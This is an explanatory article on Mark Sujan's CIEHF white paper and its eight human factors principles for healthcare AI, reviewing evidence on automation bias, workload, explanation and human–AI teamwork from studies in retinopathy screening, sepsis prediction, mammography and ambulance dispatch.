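# Mark Sujan, the CIEHF White Paper and the Eight Human Factors Principles for Healthcare AI

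## The white paper, its makers and the systems view behind it

The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) is the UK professional body for human factors and ergonomics (HFE), the discipline that studies how people interact with the other parts of a work system and designs the system for performance and well-being. On 21 September 2021 it published *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 45-page white paper whose lead author was the safety scientist Mark Sujan. Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) restated the argument the following February in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, a four-page article in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*.

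In both documents, Sujan and his co-authors argue that developers, buyers and regulators should judge a healthcare AI tool by its effect on the whole clinic, including the staff and patients who work with it, instead of by its accuracy alone. They call this taking a systems perspective. Developers usually test these tools on a narrow task, such as finding disease in a set of stored images, and often report the result as a contest between the machine and a doctor. The hard problems appear later, when nurses, doctors and patients have to work with the tool in a clinic. The eight principles cover the areas to assess: situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, human–AI teaming, training, relationships and ethics.

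In 2021 this was partly a complaint about where the money was going. The NHS AI Lab had £250 million of government funding, but of the 38 applications that won support in the second round of its AI Award, only five had reached initial adoption in the health service. The research behind such tools was thin. CIEHF cited a review in the *BMJ* that judged claims of AI outperforming clinicians to be probably overstated, and another that found no robust evidence that machine-learning decision support improved clinicians' performance.

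### Systems, and work as people actually do it

In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), Sujan describes human factors as studying work as it really happens and then thinking, with the people who do it, about how to improve the system. He rejects the view, common among outsiders, that the term is a polite name for human error. In practice, his approach means changing the design before telling anyone to behave differently.

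A hospital ward is a sociotechnical system, in which people, tools, tasks, surroundings and organisation interact to produce the outcome. HFE specialists think these parts almost never contribute separately, so a hospital can rarely hand one task to an algorithm, leave everything else alone and work out the overall gain from the change in that task.

CIEHF illustrates the point with an infusion pump that checks the patient's identity, calculates the rate and adjusts the dose without a nurse. In theory, the pump replaces the double check by a second nurse, but nurses often also use that check to teach each other and discuss the case. The written procedure doesn't mention this, so a developer who works from it will remove that opportunity without noticing.

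Human factors specialists describe this gap as the difference between work-as-imagined, the job as designers or procedures suppose it to be, and work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. Studying work-as-done requires interviews, observation and a method for recording the results. One method CIEHF recommends is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which helps an analyst reason about how everyday activities affect one another. An analyst applying it to the pump would ask whether the device can control blood sugar and also how it exchanges information with nurses, doctors and the electronic record.

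CIEHF describes the wider system using SEIPS, a model named after the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety. SEIPS divides a work system into people, tasks, tools and equipment, physical environment and organisational structure, surrounded by an external environment of laws and national targets. These elements interact to produce processes such as cancer screening. The processes lead to outcomes for patients, staff and organisations, and what people learn from those outcomes feeds back into the system. The most recent version, SEIPS 3.0, centres on the patient and follows a journey that may last years and involve many separate providers. An evaluator can use the model to decide where to look, but not to work out which interaction will matter most or by how much, so its use to a buyer is limited without fieldwork.

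### The ironies of automation

Much of the thinking in the white paper is older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published a short paper on the "ironies of automation", which CIEHF summarises and applies to clinical tools. Designers automate the parts of a process they understand, to rely less on fallible people. People are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, along with every situation in which the automation fails.

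So the human is left with the hardest part of the job and is less prepared for it than before. Someone who takes over from a machine needs the skills they haven't been practising because the machine was doing the work, and usually needs them under time pressure. They also know less about the situation, because people build up that knowledge by doing the task and seeing the results. Between emergencies, they have to recognise when the machine is wrong, even though it was bought to do better than they could. People are also bad at watching a reliable process for long periods.

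CIEHF's modern example is the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road. The software at first failed to classify the pedestrian correctly and did not alert the safety driver, who was watching a television show on a phone. The crash offers only an analogy for hospitals. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance on automation came to light through transport accidents, and a radiologist reading a scan alongside an AI is actively working, unlike someone sitting at a wheel with nothing to do. The comparison fits best where the device acts by itself, as the infusion pump would.

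The white paper responds to Bainbridge by proposing that designers split a job into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and then choose a level of automation for each stage. In an ambulance call centre, for example, software might listen to the call and flag a possible cardiac arrest while the call handler still decides the priority. Danish researchers had already built a similar tool, which recognised cardiac arrest with higher sensitivity than call handlers did but slightly lower specificity. In a randomised trial, however, call handlers who had the tool's support were not significantly better at recognising cardiac arrest. This is a clear demonstration of the central claim, but CIEHF mentions it only in a footnote.

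### The Thai eye clinics

The white paper devotes a box to one case, Google Health's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and about 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks. Google's system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

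For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a Google deep learning system. The fieldwork lasted eight months, according to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Google's engineers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, a sensible precaution in a laboratory. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

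When the software rejected a photograph, nurses retook it or tried to edit it. Patients whose photographs still failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also needed to upload every image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients."

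That story includes every element of SEIPS: the lighting, the camera and the connection, the pace of the task, the nurses' own judgement of an image, and a rule that turned "ungradable" into "refer". None of them would show up in an accuracy figure. Beede reports that the team responded by changing the study protocol, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This cut needless referrals without any change to the algorithm.

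The study's observations and interviews at eleven sites can show how a tool disrupts a clinic, but not how common the disruption is elsewhere or whether it harmed any patient's sight. The tool also let nurses identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme, reported 94.7% accuracy for the system in a cohort of 7,651 patients. Google now says the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings in clinics around the world. The clinics' early troubles are therefore best understood as the result of introducing a good classifier without first studying the clinical work around it.

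### The sepsis model

The white paper's other main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis (a severe and often fatal response to infection). Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, had installed it at hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

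The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that only 12% of alerts were right, so a clinician would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

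Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict when clinicians are about to recognize sepsis, which they can do without its help. Singh criticized the definition as having little clinical meaning but did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

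This study is weaker support for the systems view than the Thai one. The researchers worked from records and never watched a clinician respond to an alert, so they inferred the large burden of alert fatigue from the number of alerts. They did establish that a hospital should not trust a supplier's accuracy figure. The later literature helps CIEHF's case more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the same model in different settings produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good.

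Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals could tune to their own historical data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. Yet with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and the score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. Despite the better predictions, the hospitals still had much the same practical problem of who answers the alerts and how often. More than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025.

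### How the white paper came about

Sujan had already made most of the white paper's argument. In 2019 he and eight co-authors published an article on the human factors problems that AI would bring to patient care: over-reliance, fading skills, handover between machine and clinician, and less contact with patients. CIEHF cites this article for its central claim. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same challenges as ones shared across industries. Sujan was then working at the consultancy Human Reliability Associates.

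Also in 2020, the CIEHF set up a special interest group on digital health and AI, which Sujan founded and chaired; Kate Preston later became co-chair. The white paper was written mainly through this group. It was funded by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York that works on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. According to the University of York, people from regulatory bodies explained what guidance they needed and commented on the text as it developed, while the special interest group shaped the guidance, drawing on the existing HFE literature.

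Sujan's four co-authors were Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham, Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, Rachel Pool of NHS England and Nick Chozos of the consultancy Adelard. The white paper also names eight partner organisations and another 25 contributors, including people from the British Standards Institution, NHS Digital and universities in Latin America. The partners are not entirely independent of the project, since they include the York programme that paid for part of the work and Human Factors Everywhere, the consultancy of which Sujan was managing director. In 2022, Sujan and two colleagues declared that they had all co-written the white paper and that Sujan sat on the CIEHF's governing Council.

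The University of York's *New white paper on human factors in healthcare AI published* (2021), dated 21 September, announces the white paper's publication "today". In his 2024 profile, Sujan places the white paper "back in 2020", the year the group began. The later date is right, because the white paper mentions a training pathway that the CIEHF launched in July 2021.

Sujan came to healthcare from other hazardous industries, including railways, petrochemicals and air traffic control. The *Patient Safety Spotlight interview with Mark Sujan* records that he worked part-time as a senior educator at the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch while running Human Factors Everywhere. He stayed on when the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced the branch in 2023. In September 2024 York announced his appointment as Chair in Safety Science at its Centre for Assuring Autonomy,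 which succeeded the programme that funded the white paper. He is a Fellow of the CIEHF. HSSIB's *Mark Sujan*, a staff profile last updated on 1 December 2025, lists him as professor at York, senior investigation science educator at HSSIB, trustee of the CIEHF and chair of its group on AI and digital health.

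## Situation awareness, workload, automation bias and explanation

The white paper's first four principles cover what the person using the tool knows about the patient, how hard they have to work, when they defer to the software and whether they can find out why it gave its answer. CIEHF treats the four as linked. For example, automation that reduces a clinician's workload often also weakens their grasp of the situation.

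### Situation awareness

CIEHF says designers should ask how AI can support people's situation awareness instead of eroding it. It uses the three-level definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together, and anticipates what will happen next. For example, an anaesthetist notices the patient's heart rate, oxygen level and test results, works out why the vital signs have suddenly changed, and predicts how the patient will respond to a particular drug and dose.

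An AI tool can interfere with situation awareness because a doctor who used to gather the readings now gets a summary in the form of a recommendation, and knows less about the readings behind it. A doctor's attention can also drift when they only supervise the tool. CIEHF argues that designers can't decide what a device should tell its user by studying that device alone, because a clinician may be dealing with several at once.

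The white paper then extends the idea to the whole system. In the distributed model of situation awareness, people and machines each hold part of the awareness a task needs, and they exchange information through conversation, displays, alarms and data entry. The AI counts as aware in this model, so its designers have to specify what information it needs as well as what information it should give others. For example, the software cannot account for a treatment that nobody has recorded, which could be catastrophic if the software is controlling a drug.

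Endsley objects to this extension because she defines situation awareness as knowledge in a person's mind. A monitor can display the right number, but nobody is aware of it until someone reads and understands it. Defenders of the distributed model, including Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, reply that they are describing a property of the whole system and don't claim that a machine is aware in the way a person is. They think studying individual minds misses failures in how information moves through the system. Salmon and Chris Baber, two of the white paper's five authors, also co-wrote the 2006 paper that CIEHF cites for the distributed model, so its prominence is not surprising. A hospital can use the model without deciding what "aware" should mean, provided it remembers Endsley's point that displaying information doesn't ensure the team knows it.

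CIEHF highlights the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for measuring awareness. An analyst first works out what someone needs to know to do the task, then runs a simulation, freezing it at several points to ask questions at each of the three levels of awareness. A design team could run the same scenario with two versions of a tool to see which one leaves clinicians better informed.

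Measuring situation awareness with questions takes a lot of preparation. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* started with 35 questions, dropped five after a pilot and three more after experts had rated them, and ended with 27. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* found that only two of six primary studies tried to measure awareness, and one of those simplified the method by asking all its questions after the simulation had ended.

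Eye tracking is another method on CIEHF's list. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used it in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study of 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation on an AI screen. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and two of the six were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses.

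Nineteen physicians produced usable eye-tracking data. They looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but their attention to the chart and the monitor did not increase. So they seem to have noticed that something was wrong without going back to the patient's data to find out why. But they had already studied that data before the recommendation appeared, and may have remembered it. Gaze data show where someone looked, which is part of Endsley's first level, but are weak evidence about the other two levels.

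### Workload

CIEHF asks developers to assess workload because AI can raise it as well as lower it. Someone may have to enter data for the software, and an awkward interface takes time and patience. Both too little and too much work contribute to errors. A task can also be much more demanding for a novice than for an expert.

Electronic health records are a cautionary example of software adding to clinicians' workload. CIEHF cites a 2013 study of a US community hospital's emergency department, in which physicians spent around 40% of their time entering data and less than 30% on direct patient care. The researchers estimated that a physician might make 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift. The burden has persisted with newer software. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31% reported more than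 six hours a week of after-hours charting.

Sujan and colleagues' 2022 paper also discusses alarm fatigue, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often. Investigators identified it in major industrial accidents such as the 1994 explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. An intensive care worker may face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, so any alert a developer adds increases an already heavy load.

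Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Analysts can also compare the time a job needs with the time available, add a second task and measure how much performance on the first one drops, or record heart rate. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, complain that most evidence on human–AI interaction comes from laboratories. They propose using smartwatches and very short questionnaires that clinicians answer during real work.

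Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 professionals. Most of the studies used NASA-TLX or a version of it. The effect on workload depended on the kind of tool. AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, generally lowered workload. A sepsis alert in a children's emergency department raised the average workload score from 43 to 57. Radiologists using a tool for prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case, up from 15.7, with no significant change in how demanding they found the work. But paediatricians in one simulation rated their mental demand lower with a decision support tool (6.34) than without it (11.8). Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for scribes and very low for imaging and decision support.

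Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX Copilot made no significant difference to time, but its users' task-load ratings fell by about 40 points on a 400-point scale. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. They "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, so they still had to check the notes.

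Time and felt workload also diverged in a much larger US comparison of 8,581 clinicians. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that clinicians who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, thinks this is too little to explain the accompanying fall in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. A hospital that only timed its doctors would therefore miss much of the apparent benefit. Asking them about their workload would capture it, but could not separate it from enthusiasm for a new tool, because doctors know whether they have a scribe.

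Breast screening offers the best evidence that AI can save work on a large scale. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no worse.

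In NHS breast screening, two people read every mammogram. A further pair arbitrates when they disagree or, at some centres, whenever either reader wants to recall the woman. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Google's software replaced the second reader, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. This halved human readings but raised arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%.

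Warren and colleagues still calculate a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. That assumption may be pessimistic, because in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers assessed about 90% of the extra cases flagged by AI at least as fast as a routine mammogram. The saving looks real, but disputed cases make up a larger share of the remaining work, as the ironies of automation would suggest.

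### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely uncritically on an automated system. They follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it (an error of commission), or they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them (an error of omission). CIEHF wants designers to guard against both with explanations, training and attention to situation awareness.

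CIEHF's warning about accuracy figures applies here too, because a patient's outcome depends on what the clinician does with the output, whether it is right or wrong. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 92% on written diagnostic cases when it worked alone. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. Newer models are much stronger, but they can only help physicians who use more of their answers.

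*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI. Trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. Sánchez also reports that incorrect advice misled physicians who had completed AI literacy training, so training alone seems to offer weak protection.

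CIEHF discusses the fatal Uber crash of 2018 and quotes the psychologist Peter Hancock's remark that drivers who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required". But it also warns that automation bias is too easy to blame in hindsight. Calling it the cause of an accident faults the person and explains little. A designer can do more about the safety driver's task and the car's alerts than about the driver's bias.

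Clinicians don't always defer to AI, though. In the intensive care simulation, physicians said they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. The conditions made this easier, because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told the physicians that the tool had not been tested prospectively. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some reassurance from real consultations. It reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments, in which the researchers could not tell from doctors' notes who had received the chatbot's assessments.

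Trusting the AI too little can be just as harmful as trusting it too much. In the London breast-screening study, the software correctly recalled 93 women with cancer, but the arbitrators overruled those recalls. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 came to light later, between screening rounds or at the next one. Before arbitration, one human and the AI together caught 32% of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared between rounds; after arbitration, the figure was 9%. The arbitrators were not being foolish, since they also dismissed many false alarms. But CIEHF's wording of the principle warns only against trusting the AI too much, and on this evidence it should also cover trusting it too little.

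### Explanation and trust

The fourth principle is that AI applications should explain their behaviour and let users query it, to reduce automation bias and support trust. Developers usually provide a static explanation, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. CIEHF warns that a clinician may mistake a highlighted feature for the cause of the problem, because the software works on correlations while people tend to explain things by their causes. A static explanation also can't suit everyone, because a patient and a consultant need different explanations.

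CIEHF treats explanation as a dialogue. Following the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, it suggests that users should be able to ask why the software didn't give another answer, ask for more detail, find the smallest change that would alter the decision, and change the data to see what happens.

It gives the example of a program that tells fish from dogs. The program labels a photograph as a fish and colours the regions that favoured that answer. The user suspects that it has only recognised the sea anemones in the background, and asks which training pictures had the most influence. The user then asks what would happen without the anemones, and the program still answers "fish" and marks the supporting regions. This rules out one specific way for the program to be right by accident, which the first coloured picture could not do. A doctor might similarly ask whether a sepsis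 alert would still appear if one doubtful blood pressure reading were removed.

Trust also depends on who is blamed when something goes wrong. Sujan and colleagues point out that an AI system can log everything it does, and that clinicians will want to know how investigators would use those logs. If clinicians are presumed responsible for an incident until they prove otherwise, they may be unwilling to accept the system, however good its explanations are.

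Experiments provide little evidence that the usual explanations protect people from bad advice. Festor and colleagues put four explanations on the AI screen: how the recommended dose compared with the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs and the three most influential training examples. Physicians paid no more attention to these when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. This isn't very surprising, because a reason makes advice more persuasive even when the advice is wrong.

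A poor explanation can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. The breast-screening software drew boxes around the areas it flagged as suspicious. Warren and colleagues could check the boxes for 84 of the 93 women whose warnings the arbitrators had overruled, and in 36 of them the software had not located the cancer correctly. In those cases the arbitrators had good reason to dismiss the warning, even though the woman did have cancer.

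This evidence doesn't refute CIEHF, which had already rejected static explanations. But there is also little evidence for its preferred alternative, explanations that clinicians can interrogate. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial could question the model as they liked, and they barely improved. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later GPT-4 trial with a modest improvement. A proper test would give clinicians the same wrong advice, with a static explanation for some and one they could interrogate for others, and count how many in each group followed it.

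### Levels of automation in the ambulance call centre

Much of this depends on how much of the task the designer gives to the device. CIEHF borrows a three-level classification of medical devices. An assistive device does the same task as the clinician, as when both look for cancers on a mammogram. A device with autonomous information provides separate information, such as a measurement of heart rhythm. A device with autonomous decision makes the decision itself, as the IDx-DR eye-screening system does when a general practitioner refers a patient based on its result without interpreting the photograph.

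For finer choices, CIEHF applies its four stages to the ambulance call centre at three levels of automation.

| Automation | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Call handler asks about symptoms | Call handler prioritises symptoms | Call handler selects the priority | Call handler records the priority for the dispatcher |
| Medium | Call handler asks; AI listens and records | AI flags possible conditions; call handler prioritises symptoms | AI suggests a priority; call handler selects it | AI records the priority; call handler authorises sending it |
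| Full | AI chatbot asks about symptoms | AI prioritises symptoms | AI selects the priority | AI dispatches the ambulance |

Designers can mix the rows. CIEHF also cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that giving the AI more autonomy need not reduce the person's.

The Danish cardiac arrest tool, tested in Copenhagen, fits the medium row. Call handlers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which delays resuscitation. The software transcribes the conversation and estimates the probability of an arrest second by second. In a retrospective study of 108,607 calls, it detected 84.1% of arrests.

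Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then ran the software live on 169,049 calls. It detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the call handlers. Its specificity (the share of calls without an arrest that it correctly left unflagged) was 97.4%, compared with 99.6% for the handlers. When the software suspected an arrest, the researchers randomly showed the handler an alert or withheld it. Handlers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%), and those who didn't see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.15), and recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

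This result is less damning than it sounds. The trial counted only arrests that the software had already spotted, and handlers were catching more than 90% of those unaided. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but an improvement that large is impossible from a baseline of 90.5%. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Handlers missed 22 cardiac arrests even with an alert on the screen. About 82% of the alerts shown to handlers were false, which gave them some reason to trust their own judgement instead. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software also gave no reasons for its predictions. Alarm fatigue is a likely explanation for the missed arrests, but Blomberg and colleagues did not measure it. They suggest looking into further training for staff.

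Where ambulances are available, their figures also support a decent case for letting the software send one while the handler carries on with the call. If handlers in both groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. The service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The trial's outcomes did not include survival, and a city with no ambulances to spare might reasonably refuse this design.

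## Teamwork with AI, training, relationships and ethics

The last four principles cover how people share work with the software, keep their skills, relate to each other and to patients, and answer for mistakes. Sujan and colleagues restated the eight principles in 2022, keeping most of the wording but lengthening the principle on training and renaming the one on relationships.

The autonomous infusion pump is a good test of the principles on teamwork, training, relationships and ethics. CIEHF cites an estimate that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year and cause more than 700 deaths. Intravenous drugs are particularly prone to error. An autonomous pump might prevent some of these errors, but researchers who compared UK and US hospitals found that the effect of infusion technology on safety depended largely on the setting in which each hospital used it.

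### What teamwork requires of an AI

The fifth principle is that AI applications should be capable of good teamworking behaviours. CIEHF distinguishes taskwork, which people do separately, from teamwork, in which they coordinate to reach a shared goal. By that definition, a nurse and a pump that both manage one patient's insulin are doing teamwork.

CIEHF describes good teamwork using the "Big Five" model, which the psychologist Eduardo Salas and two colleagues published in 2005. The model consists of five behaviours and three supports that make them possible. CIEHF discusses only some of these in relation to AI, mainly mutual performance monitoring and shared mental models, but a designer could apply the whole model to the pump.

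| Element | In a human team | For an infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Someone sets priorities and coordinates the work | A named clinician sets the treatment goal and can overrule the pump |
| Mutual performance monitoring | Members keep track of each other's work while doing their own | Nurses can see what the pump is doing and why; the pump detects missed steps |
| Back-up behaviour | Members step in when a colleague is overloaded | The pump takes over adjustments when the nurse is busy, and the nurse can take them back |
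| Adaptability | The team changes its plan when circumstances change | The pump responds to a new treatment or a sudden deterioration |
| Team orientation | Members put the team's goals before their own | The pump doesn't pursue a perfect blood sugar reading at the expense of the patient's other care |
| Shared mental models (support) | Members agree on the goals and on who does what | Nurse and pump work from the same target and the same list of drugs |
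| Mutual trust (support) | Members rely on each other and admit mistakes | Nurses rely on the pump as far as its record justifies, and it reports its own faults |
| Closed-loop communication (support) | The receiver confirms a message and the sender checks that confirmation | The pump repeats back each instruction and checks that someone has acknowledged its warnings |

Building closed-loop communication into a pump is routine engineering. Monitoring the nurse is much harder, as CIEHF acknowledges, because the pump would need information about each person's role and current work. This monitoring would also put staff under surveillance, which CIEHF doesn't discuss. Team orientation and mutual trust hardly apply to a pump, because it has no interests of its own to set aside.

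The model is most useful for showing what the hospital loses without the second nurse. Her check is mutual performance monitoring, in which she looks at a colleague's work before the drug reaches the patient. The pump can compare the prescription with the patient's identity, probably more reliably than a tired nurse can. But nobody then checks the pump unless the hospital gives someone that job and the information to do it. Nurses also taught each other in the conversation that went with the check, so the hospital needs to make time for that elsewhere in the working day.

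### Handing over from the AI to a clinician

In the 2022 paper, Sujan and colleagues also suggest that developers consider a set format for handovers from AI to clinicians. At some point the software will reach a situation it can't manage, and a clinician will have to take over. The software first has to detect this and then pass on what the clinician needs to know. Even handovers between human professionals are error-prone, so hospitals use set formats for them, such as one that covers age, time, mechanism, injuries, signs and treatments, in that order.

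A pump's handover might include the drug and current rate, the last few changes and the reasons for them, the reading that triggered the handover, and how soon someone has to act. A nurse called from another bed could absorb that in a few seconds, whereas with only an alarm she would have to work it out herself.

But a format only helps with the second step. If a faulty sensor reports a normal blood sugar level, nothing triggers a handover and the pump carries on giving insulin. Designers therefore also need to let clinicians take control unprompted, which requires someone to monitor the patient.

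### Tool or teammate

The two documents differ on whether to think of AI as a team member. CIEHF wrote that "we might not wish to think of AI as the new team member", but argued that AI would have a more active role in teams than earlier automation. By 2022, Sujan and colleagues thought it could become "more like a new team member than just a new tool".

Ben Shneiderman, whose work on levels of autonomy CIEHF cites approvingly, objects to treating AI as a teammate. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes his complaint that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. He prefers "supertools", which people control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports his worry that responsibility becomes ambiguous once people talk as if a machine shared in the decision. His critics reply that he wrongly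 assumes a teammate must be humanlike, when a machine can cooperate on a problem without pretending to be a person.

Researchers haven't agreed on what a human–AI team is either. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) looked for experiments on human–AI teaming. They discarded 111 of the 252 papers they read because these used the term for any system containing people and AI and gave no further details of the setup. The 53 papers they analysed covered five kinds of team, so they doubt that findings transfer from one kind to another. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of this research is on what Hughes and Habli call an assistant, where one person and one AI work in sequence and the person always starts the exchange.

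Shneiderman has the stronger argument on responsibility, because a nurse can't share the blame with a pump. But a designer who calls the pump a tool can still ask the Big Five questions, such as who monitors whom and who steps in when someone is overloaded.

### Do clinicians and AI do better together?

CIEHF believes that organisations often fail to exploit the value of combining AI with human expertise. It also cites an experiment suggesting that AI can make high-performing teams worse. There is now far more evidence, most of it from outside medicine.

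*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, compares people working with AI against people working alone. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied a great deal between studies.

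An earlier version of this analysis, from 2024, suggests why. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in that version, humans and AI together beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A stronger human can usually tell which of the AI's suggestions to ignore, while a weaker one often overrules the AI when it is right. If that pattern holds, better models will make teamwork harder to justify on accuracy alone.

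The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports pooled sensitivity of 79% with AI and 66% without, and specificity of 87% with AI and 82% without, although the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which physicians did modestly better on clinical consultations with AI help, but still scored below the best language models working alone.

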